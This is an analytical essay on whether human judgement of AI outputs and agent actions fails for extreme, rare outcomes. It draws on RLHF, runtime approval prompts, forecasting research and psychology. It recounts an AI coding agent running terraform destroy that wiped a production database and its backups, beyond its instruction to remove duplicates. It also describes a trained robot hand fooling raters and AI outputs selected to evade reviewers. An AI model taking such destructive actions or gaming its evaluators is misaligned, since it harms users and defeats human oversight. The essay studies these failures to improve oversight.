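# Is human judgement least reliable where AI stakes are highest?

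## What the question means

Human judgement is used both in training AI systems and in running them. People rate a system's outputs, and developers train the system on those ratings. People also check what a system does once it is in use, and can correct or stop it, which is known as oversight. If human judgement gets worse as outcomes become larger, rarer or more strongly felt, it will be least reliable where mistakes do the most harm.

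In February 2026 the engineer Alexey Grigorev had to make a judgement of this sort late in the evening. He was moving a website to Amazon's cloud with Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic. (An agent is an AI model that acts through software tools, such as by running commands or sending messages.) The agent was using Terraform, a program that builds and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a "state file" listing what exists. Grigorev had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform began to build everything a second time. He stopped it and told the agent to remove only the duplicates. The agent later said it would run `terraform destroy` because this would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev did not stop it because this "looked logical", he recalled in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, written under the name alexeyondata. He had not noticed that the agent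 had unpacked the old state file, which listed the live systems of an online course platform. The command deleted the platform's database, including one table of 1,943,200 rows, and its automatic backups. Amazon's staff found a hidden copy and restored the data 24 hours later.

Most developers face the same judgement when prompted to allow or deny a command. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine and nearly always is, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The developer has a few seconds to decide from one line of text, after a long run of requests that did no harm.

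### Extreme, rare and intense outcomes

An extreme outcome is one with very large harm or benefit. The threshold is a matter of convention, and conventions differ widely. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) had in mind damage such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the largest AI developers, sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" much lower, at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures. The loss of Grigorev's database was bad for him but falls far below both thresholds.

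A rare outcome is one that occurs in a small share of cases, however serious or trivial it is. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's own model to classify 998,481 actions that agents took through its service. About 0.8% appeared irreversible. The paper's example is sending an email to a customer, which is rare in this sense but usually trivial. Rarity also depends on what one counts. An accident that happens once in a million commands will happen about once a day on a service that runs a million commands a day.

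Intensity is how strongly one person feels an experience. A kidney stone is agonizing, but it is common and hurts one person at a time. A cyberattack that took $11 from each of 100 million people would exceed California's $1 billion threshold without causing anyone agony. Some extreme harms are also common. Road traffic, for example, kills more than a million people worldwide every year.

Judgement could go wrong in each of these cases for a different reason. Someone may overlook a rare danger but judge it well once it is pointed out. Someone else may handle small probabilities well but react to a million deaths much as they would to a thousand. Evidence that people do one of these tasks badly is therefore weak evidence about the others. Stakes are different because they depend on the consequences of a wrong judgement. A student who misjudges the death toll of a medieval famine is wrong about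 an extreme outcome, but the mistake has almost no consequences.

### Prediction, evaluation, bias and noise

Grigorev made an error of prediction. He knew that losing the database would be bad, but he was wrong about what the command would do. Judgement also involves evaluation, which means deciding how bad an outcome would be, or which of two bad outcomes is worse. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, a review of research on doctors' judgements, distinguishes the two by whether there is a true value to aim for. A predictive judgement has one, even if nobody can ever check it, but an evaluative judgement often has none, so we cannot mark it right or wrong in the same way.

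Even predictions are hard to score when the outcomes are rare. The usual test is calibration, the agreement between the probabilities a person states and how often the events happen. Suppose a certain kind of command has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying something valuable, and a reviewer puts the chance at 1 in 1,000,000. After 10,000 such commands, there is still a 37% chance that nothing has been destroyed, in which case the reviewer will look well calibrated. That chance falls to 5% only after about 30,000 commands.

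Errors also differ in how they are spread. Bias is error that runs in the same direction across judges or occasions, and noise is error that scatters. Say that five reviewers score the harm a command would do on a scale from 0 to 10, that the right score is 7, and that they answer 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. Their average is 5, so the bias is −2. Their answers also scatter around that average, with a variance of 2. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, which applies the work of Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein to cancer treatment, gives the formula that joins the two:

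mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Here the squared bias is 4 and the squared noise is 2, which add up to 6, the average of the five squared errors (16, 9, 4, 1 and 0). Some of the noise comes from reviewers who are generally harsher than their colleagues, some from reviewers who react differently to particular cases, and some from temporary causes such as tiredness.

Kahneman remarked in Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that one cannot find noise in a single judgement, only across many. But one can measure it without knowing the right answer, by giving several people the same case. Bias is harder to measure because it requires a true value for comparison, and there may be none for an event that has never happened. For extreme outcomes, it is therefore easier to establish that reviewers agree than that they are unbiased, and reviewers who agree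 may still share a bias. Averaging the five scores above would remove the scatter, but the result would still be two points too low.

### Where the judgements go

Ratings shape an AI system through reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides this method into three steps. First, people look at examples of the system's output, often two answers to the same request, and say which is better. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those verdicts as a score. Finally, they adjust the original system so that its outputs get high scores. The reward model can score far more outputs than people could read, but it learns the raters' mistakes as well as their good judgements. The paper describes an experiment in which people rated a simulated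 robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned instead to place itself between the raters' viewpoint and the object, because the raters saw only flat images and could not tell the difference. Someone rating medical or financial advice has a similar problem, because they must guess from the text alone what would happen if a person took the advice, and then decide how bad that would be.

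Oversight of actions works on one case at a time. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) uses the term "runtime approval" for cases where the agent pauses and hands the decision to a person. Some products or settings pause before every action, and others only when software estimates that the risk is high. People can also let an agent run and interrupt it when something looks wrong, which Anthropic found experienced users do more often than new ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check would replace most approval prompts for users on several subscription plans, though the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Human reviewers therefore make fewer decisions, and a larger share of those are the kind Grigorev got wrong.

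### What an error in the tail costs

An action might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 billion loss, the size of California's threshold, while a reviewer judges the chance to be 1 in 1,000,000. The expected loss, meaning the probability multiplied by the size of the harm, is $100,000, but the reviewer puts it at $1,000, an error of $99,000. If a reviewer judges a 50% chance of losing $1,000 to be 60%, they put the expected loss at $600 instead of $500, an error of $100.

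If a $5,000 safeguard would remove the $1 billion risk entirely, it is clearly worth buying at the true figure but not at the reviewer's. In the $1,000 case, the misjudgement changes the decision only if the safeguard costs between $500 and $600. Overestimating the risk is expensive too. A reviewer who put the 1 in 10,000 chance at 1 in 100 would calculate an expected loss of $10 million, and might block work worth many times the real risk.

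These sums matter more when harms have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large values are unusual but common enough to dominate the average. If agents make 1,000 mistakes, of which 999 cost $100 each and one costs $10 million, the average cost is about $10,100, and the one large mistake accounts for 99% of it. A reviewer who has dealt with a random half of these mistakes has an even chance of never having seen the large one. That reviewer would conclude from experience that a mistake by an agent costs $100.

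This arithmetic shows only that the same carelessness does more harm in extreme cases, which would be true even if people judged those cases exactly as well as ordinary ones. It doesn't show that people do misjudge such chances by a factor of a hundred.

### What "least reliable" could mean

Whether judgement is worse in the tail depends partly on the yardstick. The two misjudgements above come out in opposite orders on different measures:

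| Measure | 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $1 billion, judged 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% chance of losing $1,000, judged 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error in the probability | 0.0099 percentage points | 10 percentage points |
| Proportional error | 100 times too low | 1.2 times too high |
| Added Brier penalty | about 0.00000001 | 0.01 |
| Error in the expected loss | $99,000 | $100 |

The Brier score, a standard measure of probability forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). The table gives the average penalty that the misjudgement adds. By this measure, the reviewer who is off by $99,000 does about a million times better than the one who is off by $100. A study that scored people this way could report excellent judgement of rare catastrophes, and the report would be correct by the Brier score.

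Unreliability could also mean disagreement among judges, which need not increase with error. *The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions*, a study of economists' forecasts, set out to test a model in which the average forecaster's error grows as the true value becomes more extreme, but the spread among forecasters does not. If that held for reviewers of AI systems, checking how far they agree would not reveal their larger errors in extreme cases.

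When a reviewer can only answer yes or no, one can measure reliability by counting missed dangers or by counting all wrong decisions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which broke a restriction that the user had set. One request was to send an approved auditor a file containing raw invoice rows, which the user had said not to share. With a conventional prompt, volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests and 91.7% of the harmless ones. With a display that spelled out the combined effect of the agent's steps, they approved 24.2% and 85.8%, and overall accuracy rose from 68.3% to 80.8%. Each display had only 20 volunteers, so the rates are imprecise, but Hossain and colleagues were right to report approval rates for both kinds of request, since a reviewer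 who denied everything would miss no dangers but would also block every harmless request.

The ranking would reverse if unsafe requests were rare. If they made up 1 in 1,000 and reviewers stayed just as alert, which is a generous assumption, the conventional prompt would yield about 91.6% correct decisions and the fuller display 85.8%, because nearly all the decisions would concern harmless requests. A reviewer who approved everything would be right 99.9% of the time but would catch no unsafe requests. Out of every 1,000 requests, the fuller display would lead people to refuse about 58 more harmless ones and stop about 0.3 more unsafe ones, or roughly 190 needless refusals for each extra unsafe request stopped. That trade would be well worth making to prevent a $1 billion loss, but not to prevent a misdirected email.

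## The case that judgement is worst at the extremes

People usually get good at a judgement by making it many times and finding out how each case turned out. Nobody can do that with the worst catastrophes. Writers on psychology, ethics and engineering have each developed part of this thought, mostly without AI in mind. Put together, their argument goes like this:

1. Intuition, meaning judgement that comes to mind without deliberate reasoning, is reliable only where there are regular signs of what will happen and the judge has learned them through practice with feedback.
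2. Extreme outcomes are mostly rare, and nobody can repeat the worst ones for practice.
3. Intuition about extreme outcomes is therefore untrained.
4. Untrained intuition goes wrong more often than trained intuition.
5. People who oversee AI systems depend mainly on intuition, even when the stakes are extreme.
6. Their judgement is therefore least reliable about extreme outcomes.

### How intuition gets trained

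Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while the psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein looked for points of disagreement and found few. They describe skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back an answer stored in memory. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit, for example, could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not say how.

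Recognition of this kind needs stable links between observable signs and what happens next, and long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Burning buildings and sick infants give usable signs, but share prices do not, so a trader can practise for decades without gaining any skill at predicting them. The dependence of skill on such conditions is the best-supported step in the argument. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

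Rare events often don't meet those conditions, even for experts. Kahneman and Klein note that weather forecasters predict ordinary temperatures and rainfall better than hail, and that firefighters had no chance to learn how a skyscraper behaves in a fire when the heat shielding on its structure is damaged. Loan officers are poor at picking out the few borrowers who will default, and statistical formulas have largely taken over that job. But a formula needs many similar past cases, and we don't have them for the worst failures of AI systems.

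People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who was good at predicting which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease. Someone who approves an agent's commands has a milder version of this problem. Nearly every approval ends well, including the careless ones, so experience reinforces approving commands without reading them. On this account, the reviewer's intuition about disasters may be worse than that of someone with no practice, because the reviewer has learned not to expect them.

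### Operators who only watch

Better automation gives people even less practice at handling failures. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge considered factories and aircraft in which a machine does the routine work and a person takes over when something goes wrong. Skills fade without use, so an operator who once moved a chemical process smoothly to a new setting may, after a long spell of watching, make it swing back and forth around the target. They may then be unable to tell whether a fault or their own handling is causing the swings. Yet the abnormal conditions in which operators take over require more skill than usual.

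They also need to know what the process has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who must take over suddenly doesn't have that time. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. She also reported a concern that automated plants relied on people who had gained their skills by running the plants manually, and that their successors would lack those skills. Engineers who approve an agent's commands without ever having typed such commands themselves could lack skills in the same way.

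Bainbridge recommends simulators, which can give operators experience of rare failures that are already understood. But nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training can teach only general strategies for handling one.

One of her observations counts against this case. Sudden, complete breakdowns are relatively easy to identify, while the failures that escape notice are often gradual ones that the automatic controls compensate for until it is too late. A large harm may therefore be easier to notice than a small one, at least once it has begun, but noticing it helps little when a command deletes a database in seconds.

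### Whether practice on small harms carries over

Many extreme outcomes are large versions of familiar ones. Deleting a company's only database is the same operation as deleting a test copy, and engineers get plenty of practice with small deletions. The sign that Grigorev missed was an old state file listing live systems, and an engineer could learn to check for one after a mistake that did little damage.

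Rarity also depends on who is judging. A house fire is rare for a household but routine for a fire commander. Likewise, most reviewers will never see a one-in-a-million accident, but a central team at a large service could study one daily and so get practice at judging them.

How far practice carries over depends on how alike the cases are. Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, gives the example of someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean, who may do well in the Mediterranean but not at ice fishing in Manitoba. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* that people can also be misled when only the size of a hazard changes. He draws on studies of flood plains, where people treated the floods they had recently experienced as the largest worth worrying about. When dams and levees made floods less frequent, people took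 fewer precautions, and each remaining flood did so much more damage that average yearly damage rose. He concludes that "the past experience of small hazards sets a perceived upper bound on risks".

That claim is broad for evidence from one kind of hazard, but it fits deleted data well. A developer who has restored data from backups ten times has learned that deletions can be undone. In Grigorev's case, the command deleted the automatic backups too. Experience with small harms seems likely to help people see a harm coming, but less likely to help them judge how large it could be. People have no experience of human extinction, and Yudkowsky suspects that they underestimate the risk for that reason.

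### Unfamiliar problems and very large numbers

Most of these examples concern prediction, but the psychologist Joshua Greene makes a parallel argument about evaluation in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014). His No Cognitive Miracles Principle holds that our automatic emotional responses work well only where trial and error has shaped them, through evolution, culture or our own lives. People may fear snakes by inheritance, guns because others taught them to, and hot stoves because they once touched one. Greene calls a problem unfamiliar when all three kinds of experience are inadequate, and says "it would be a cognitive miracle if we had reliably good moral instincts" about it. He argues that we should rely less on emotional responses and more on conscious reasoning for such problems. He accepts the odd consequence that some people with abnormal emotional responses, possibly including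 psychopaths, should make better decisions than healthy people in some cases.

Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, objects that nobody can say which problems are unfamiliar. Greene's example is learning to drive, but a learner can already judge distances and read signs, and has probably spent years as a passenger. On the other hand, no two decisions are exactly alike, so every problem is unfamiliar in some respect. Dale would abandon the concept. For people overseeing AI systems, it seems enough to treat familiarity as a matter of degree and measure it by how many comparable cases a reviewer has followed through to the outcome. The drawback is that the principle then no longer specifies when to stop trusting intuition.

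The philosopher John Broome (2004) has a similar worry about size in *Weighing lives*. Early bridge builders could judge a log by eye because they had handled wood and stone for years. When builders began to span broad rivers with steel, they had to calculate because their intuition failed (the cables of a suspension bridge look far too thin). Broome thinks our moral intuitions come from dealing with the few people around us, and that tens of billions of people are "beyond intuition", even for the best philosophers.

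Pummer (2013), in *Intuitions about large number cases*, replies that we can work up to large numbers from ones we can imagine. Many people feel that two years of excruciating torture for one person is worse than any number of mild, minute-long hangnail pains, each felt by a different person. Broome would say that they cannot picture enough hangnails to know. Pummer asks them to compare the torture with 4 years' worth of hangnail pain, then 8, 16 and so on up to 128. If the hangnails became worse at some total, our confidence should start to slip as we approached it, but Pummer finds that for many people it does not.

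This reply is weaker than it looks. Getting from 128 years to a billion takes another 23 doublings. More importantly, people's confidence would also stay steady if, as Broome suspects, they were not responding to the number. But Mogensen (2022), in *Against Large Number Scepticism*, considers several kinds of psychological evidence for that suspicion, including scope insensitivity (valuing a harm almost the same however many it affects), and argues that none of it should convince us.

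Many judgements about large harms do not depend on this dispute. As Pummer points out, we do not need to picture 7 billion hangnail pains to know that they are worse than 100,000, other things equal. A reviewer choosing between two data leaks that differ only in size can compare the numbers. The difficulty comes when the reviewer has to weigh the number of people harmed against how badly each is harmed, for example one person's permanent injury against the theft of $11 from each of 100 million people.

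### Untested judgements may still be right

A judgement can be right even if no feedback has tested it. People who have never seen a nuclear war are right that one would be terrible. Kahneman and Klein say only that intuitions are less trustworthy without specific experience behind them. We also can't infer the direction of an error from a lack of training. In a 1978 study that Yudkowsky describes, people severely overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones, which is the opposite of what the flood studies might lead us to expect.

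Evidence of actual mistakes is needed to show that judgement is unreliable and not just untested. Yudkowsky cites a 1977 experiment on overconfidence, in which people said which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. They were reasonably well calibrated at odds of up to 3 to 1. But they were right only 73% of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, and 90% of the time when they gave odds of a million to one or more.

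The questions were about ordinary facts, so the experiment tested extreme confidence, not judgement of extreme outcomes. Some of the error is unavoidable, since anyone who misreads one question in fifty cannot be right 99.9999% of the time. But a reviewer who dismisses a disaster as a one-in-a-million chance is claiming the same extreme confidence, and will probably feel no doubt. Kahneman and Klein found no subjective marker that separates correct intuitions from faulty ones, so an untrained judgement can feel just like a trained one.

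Such evidence is even harder to get for evaluations. Broome observes that an engineer's mistake comes to light when the bridge falls down, but that nothing similar ever exposes a mistake in moral theory. He takes this as a reason for extra care. It also leaves few ways to prove that our evaluations are worst at the extremes. Someone making that claim can show that a person's answers contradict one another, but can't directly show which answer is wrong.

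### Reasoning instead of intuition

Even if intuition fails at the extremes, judgement may not, because people can also reason. Greene and Broome recommend reasoning, and bridge building suggests it can work. People can multiply a 1 in 10,000 chance by $1 billion without an intuitive sense of catastrophe. Grigorev could have opened the state file and seen what the command would delete.

First, though, Grigorev would have had to notice that this command deserved more attention than the others. Klein emphasises that good experts recognise when a case fits no familiar pattern, as some doctors do before they start deliberately searching for a diagnosis. Kahneman is more struck by professionals who remain confident in tasks where they have no skill. Grigorev thought that the command "looked logical", which is closer to what Kahneman describes. A reviewer with a few seconds per request has little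 chance to notice that one is unusual.

Reasoning also depends on what goes into it. Greene warns that people who deliberate without understanding how their intuitions go wrong may simply strike a compromise between good and bad ones. Bainbridge says operators acquire a working knowledge of a plant mainly by applying it and seeing the results, so lack of practice weakens reasoning as well as intuition. Formal models don't guarantee success either. Yudkowsky cites Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose founders included two Nobel laureates in economics. Its model, based on past markets, gave a negligible probability to what happened in 1998, when the fund lost more than $500 million in a single day.

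Yudkowsky contrasts such failures with lotteries, whose organisers can calculate a 1 in 100 million chance and stake their business on it because precise observations have confirmed their model. Some questions about AI agents are almost as easy to answer, such as which files a given command will delete. But nobody has a comparable model of how likely an AI system is to cause tens of thousands of deaths. Explicit reasoning is therefore a good answer to the argument for many serious accidents, if reviewers have time for it, but a much weaker one for the worst outcomes.

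### What the view predicts

These mistakes might come from the questions people face, the information on the screen or the time allowed, rather than from the extremity of the stakes. Suppose reviewers get equally clear information about a possible $1,000 loss and a possible $1 billion loss, with the same wording and ample time. If extremity itself is the cause, their estimates should still have a larger percentage error for the $1 billion loss. If the procedure is the cause, most of that gap should disappear.

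A second test would vary how reviewers are trained. One group could review several hundred simulated failures, learning the outcome of each immediately, while another spent the same hours approving ordinary requests. If practice with feedback is what matters, the first group should get better at catching dangerous requests, but its advantage should shrink for failures unlike those in the simulation. The second group should become more confident but no more accurate. If the problem is instead the review procedure, a clearer display should help both groups about equally, even with kinds of failure neither had seen.

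## The case that the fault lies in the measures and procedures

Some researchers think the reliability of human judgement depends more on the conditions in which people judge than on the size of the stakes. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer blames errors on the questions experimenters ask. Researchers who study forecasting and AI-assisted oversight more often blame reliance on one person working alone. If these researchers are right, people may judge extreme outcomes about as well as ordinary ones once they have a fair question or some help.

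### Questions that people can answer

In a standard test of statistical reasoning, people estimate the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. Among women her age who attend screening, 1% have the disease. The test detects 80% of cancers, but 9.6% of women without cancer also test positive. The correct answer is 7.8%, yet David Eddy reported in 1982 that 95 of 100 physicians estimated it at between 70% and 80%.

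Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, presented the same facts as counts, which psychologists now call natural frequencies. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those test positive, as do 95 of the other 990. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, which is again 7.8%. Sixty students in Salzburg worked through 15 problems of this kind and reasoned correctly 16% of the time with probabilities and 46% with counts. Counts require fewer steps because they already reflect how rare the disease is. In a second study, percentages describing groups of people rather than one person did not help, so the benefit seems to come from the counts themselves.

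Gigerenzer and Hoffrage conclude that the earlier experiments could not show what people are incapable of. Similarly, a pocket calculator designed for decimal numbers would give wrong answers if someone typed in binary ones, but this would not prove that it cannot multiply.

The same method works for rare dangers. Suppose 1 in 10,000 commands would destroy something valuable, and a software check flags 90% of those but also 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 commands, 10 are destructive, and the check flags 9 of them along with about 5,000 harmless ones. A flagged command therefore has about a 1 in 560 chance of being destructive, which is hard to guess from the 90% figure.

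Most people still get the wrong answer when they are given counts. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis in which 24% of people solved Bayesian problems with counts and 4% with probabilities. In their own experiment, many participants turned the counts back into probabilities and got lost in the calculation. Practical experience does not remove the difficulty. In *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, 38.8% of managers' answers were correct with counts and 19.7% with percentages.

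In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) has a similar reply to studies of overconfidence, such as the 1977 experiment on causes of death. He reports that overconfidence disappears when people estimate how many of their last ten answers were right, instead of how sure they are of each one. These estimates would help a company decide how far to trust a reviewer, but a reviewer who knows that one approval in ten is a mistake would still not know which one.

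He also points out that people looked like good intuitive statisticians in experiments that let them learn. In 1966 Amos Tversky and Ward Edwards gave each of 24 participants 1,000 trials with a random device. Later experiments, including Tversky's own with Kahneman, often used written puzzles that took a few minutes. His criticism of the puzzles is fair, but nobody can get that kind of practice with a catastrophe, as Kahneman and Klein's account implies.

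### When there may be no right probability

Gigerenzer's more radical objection is that some questions about probability have no good answer. He calls roulette a situation of risk, because we know every possible result and its chance. Under what he calls uncertainty, nobody can list everything that might happen, and he holds that we then can't meaningfully assign probabilities, even subjective ones. By that standard, asking someone for the chance that an AI system will kill tens of thousands of people does not test their judgement.

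He would instead look for simple rules that work well in the settings where people use them, an approach he calls ecological rationality. A rule that agents may never delete backups would have spared Grigorev most of his trouble, and it requires no estimate of probability. But we learn which rules work by seeing their results, and we have no such record for unprecedented disasters. Developers also have to decide whether to release a system, and if they release it, they are treating the risk as acceptable whether or not they put a number on it.

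Gigerenzer also doubts that the well-known biases do much harm. He and two colleagues searched more than a thousand articles for evidence that these biases make people poorer, less healthy or shorter-lived, and found none. This is reassuring about everyday decisions, but such a search would probably miss the errors that matter most here, because someone who ignores a one-in-a-million risk of an accident suffers no harm until the accident happens.

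### Recognising harm without measuring it

Many decisions only require someone to judge whether something is unacceptable. A reviewer might think a command would cause a $100,000 loss when it would really cause a $10 million one. If the command saves only a few minutes' work, they will refuse it either way, so the hundredfold error doesn't change the decision.

Grave harms may also be easier to spot than subtle flaws. Anyone can see that a chatbot shouldn't tell a child to drink bleach, but people often miss ordinary factual errors. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), individual raters who checked sentences from the answers of Google's Gemini models were right only 75.1% of the time. People could therefore be mediocre at judging extreme cases and still judge them better than other cases.

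Studies of harm ratings give this argument some support. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of how language models treat disabled people, four raters used the scale very differently, with median harm scores between 2 and 4, but ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. A reviewer deciding which flagged command to examine first needs only the ranking. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), most disagreements between raters were by only one point on a five-point scale.

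Saying yes or no was harder than ranking. When the *DisaBench* raters labelled each response harmful or safe, their average agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was highest for physical harm and stereotyping, as one would expect if blatant harms are easy to recognise. It was only 0.18 for "erasure", roughly the failure to take disabled people into account, which had some of the highest harm scores. There were only ten prompts about erasure, but the result suggests that people agree more about visible harms, which are not always the worst ones.

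People also can't recognise a harm that is hidden from them. Grigorev would have refused at once if the agent had asked to delete his database, but he thought he was approving the removal of duplicates. Even a yes-or-no answer can depend on the size of the harm. A hospital that could stop a cyberattack by shutting down its own network has to judge which of two serious harms is worse, and knowing that both are unacceptable does not help it choose.

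### Judging the procedure instead of the person

Important decisions rarely have to rest on one person's unaided opinion. Some researchers therefore think we should measure the reliability of the whole procedure, including any second opinions, software checks and rules about who decides what.

Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, show how much difference this can make. On 1,918 sentences with known correct labels, individual raters were 75.1% accurate, the majority verdict of several raters was 80.6% accurate, and an AI fact-checker alone was 87.7% accurate. The researchers then let people decide the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. The AI had labelled only 60.5% of these correctly, while the human majority labelled 71.3% correctly, so overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. It reached 91.3% when the raters could also see the search results and quotations that the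 AI had found. Testing only unaided individuals would have underestimated the accuracy of this last procedure by 16 percentage points.

However, raters who saw the AI's verdict and its confidence relied on them too much, a danger that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes as being "spoon-fed" the answer. Showing raters only the evidence helped at first, but stopped helping as they gained practice. The division of labour depends on the AI having low confidence in the cases it is likely to get wrong. If it were confidently wrong about an unfamiliar danger, no person would see the case.

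*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* puts the idea in mathematical form. H is a person who gives somewhat random answers to questions, and M is the procedure for deciding when to consult H and what to do with the answers. H need not be accurate as long as M(H), the procedure with that person in it, is safe. Asking more often can deal with the noise, but M must also remain safe when H is consistently wrong about some questions. This is much harder, and for extreme outcomes we may not know which questions those are.

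Forecasting researchers also tend to see the problem as one of method. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". He still thinks these forecasts are worth collecting by a set procedure, because policy debates already rest on unstated forecasts and published numbers let people say where they disagree.

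One of his own projects suggests that a better method may be hard to find. Some of its 22 participants put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and others put it at 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand one another's arguments, but their estimates hardly converged. If there is a true figure, at least one group was wrong by a factor of about 16 or more, and a careful procedure did not show which.

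AI systems can also adapt to the procedure. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which concerns AI agents that do safety research, argues that the mistakes left after optimisation tend to be those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. It adds that AI systems with shared training may make the same mistakes, which would limit how much a second AI checker helps. A procedure that gets 91% of ordinary sentences right could therefore do much worse on outputs that training has selected for getting past it.

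### Whether high stakes make people more careful

People might also correct the problem themselves by concentrating harder when more depends on the answer. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Some could earn a $1.30 bonus for a correct answer and others $130, more than a typical participant's monthly income. The tasks included the mammogram problem, estimates that an irrelevant number might distort, and puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5.

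With the larger bonus, students spent about 40% longer on each question. Their accuracy on the bat-and-ball type of puzzle rose from about 38% to 48%, but it did not clearly improve on any of the other tasks. Even with a month's income at stake, error rates ranged from 40% to 90% across tasks. A group of 68 researchers and students familiar with experimental economics had expected more, predicting on average that the larger bonus would improve performance by 25%.

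Enke and colleagues suggest that extra effort helps people resist a tempting answer but does not give them a method they lack. If so, more care would have helped Grigorev, who only had to open a file. It would be less help to someone trying to decide whether a risk is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000,000.

The wording of the questions made more difference than how much students were paid. Across all levels of payment, students solved 11% of the mammogram-type problems when the numbers were given as percentages and 26% when they were given as counts with a diagram. On a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, 14% of answers were correct, compared with 57% when the same puzzle was about checking for under-age drinkers in a bar. This is good evidence for Gigerenzer's claim that the question matters, although many students still failed the easier versions.

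Large rewards can even make people do worse, according to *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues, 2009). In one experiment, 87 residents of a rural town in India played six games of memory, coordination and puzzle-solving. The top prize for each game was 4, 40 or 400 rupees, and 400 rupees was about what an average person in rural India spent in a month. Players reached the "very good" level in 25.6% of games with the smallest prize, 22.2% with the middle one and 6.3% with the largest.

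In a second experiment, 24 MIT students could earn up to $30 or up to $300 on each of two tasks. The larger sum made them faster at pressing two keys in turn but worse at finding pairs of numbers that add up to 10. An audience had a similar effect on students in Chicago, who solved an average of 1.16 anagrams out of three in private and 0.67 in front of others.

Some caution about these results is reasonable. In 2021, Simonsohn and colleagues concluded that data in a different study involving Ariely had been deliberately manipulated, as Gigerenzer notes. It is somewhat reassuring that local assistants who did not know the hypotheses ran the experiment in India. The students in Nairobi did not get worse under pressure, perhaps because they had ample time and did not need to move their hands quickly.

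Both sets of experiments varied what the judge stood to gain, not the size of the outcome being judged. Someone who approves an agent's commands usually earns the same whether a mistake would cost $1,000 or $1 billion. They might take more care over the larger loss because other people would suffer, but neither set of experiments shows whether the extra care would improve their judgement.

### Where the disagreement lies

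People who blame extremity itself and people who blame questions or procedures expect different answers to five questions:

1. Does error grow with severity, even when the question is clear? Some apparent errors may come from the wording, as the psychologist Linda Levine argues about studies in which people predict their own feelings.
2. Can people tell very small probabilities apart? Gigerenzer's work suggests that counts should help, at least where somebody has counted. Nassim Taleb, who writes about extreme risks, objects that research on such probabilities often ignores how much would be lost.
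3. Do people see rare dangers? A harm that is obvious in a test where half the cases are harmful may go unnoticed when nearly all of them are harmless.
4. Does training magnify the errors? Raters' mistakes might largely cancel out when developers combine many ratings, or training might steer a system towards the outputs that raters misjudge.
5. Do the remedies work at the extremes? Jain and colleagues improved accuracy on ordinary facts, for which they had correct answers. Better questions, more judges or AI help might achieve less where nobody has an answer to check against.

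## Judging very intense and very large harms

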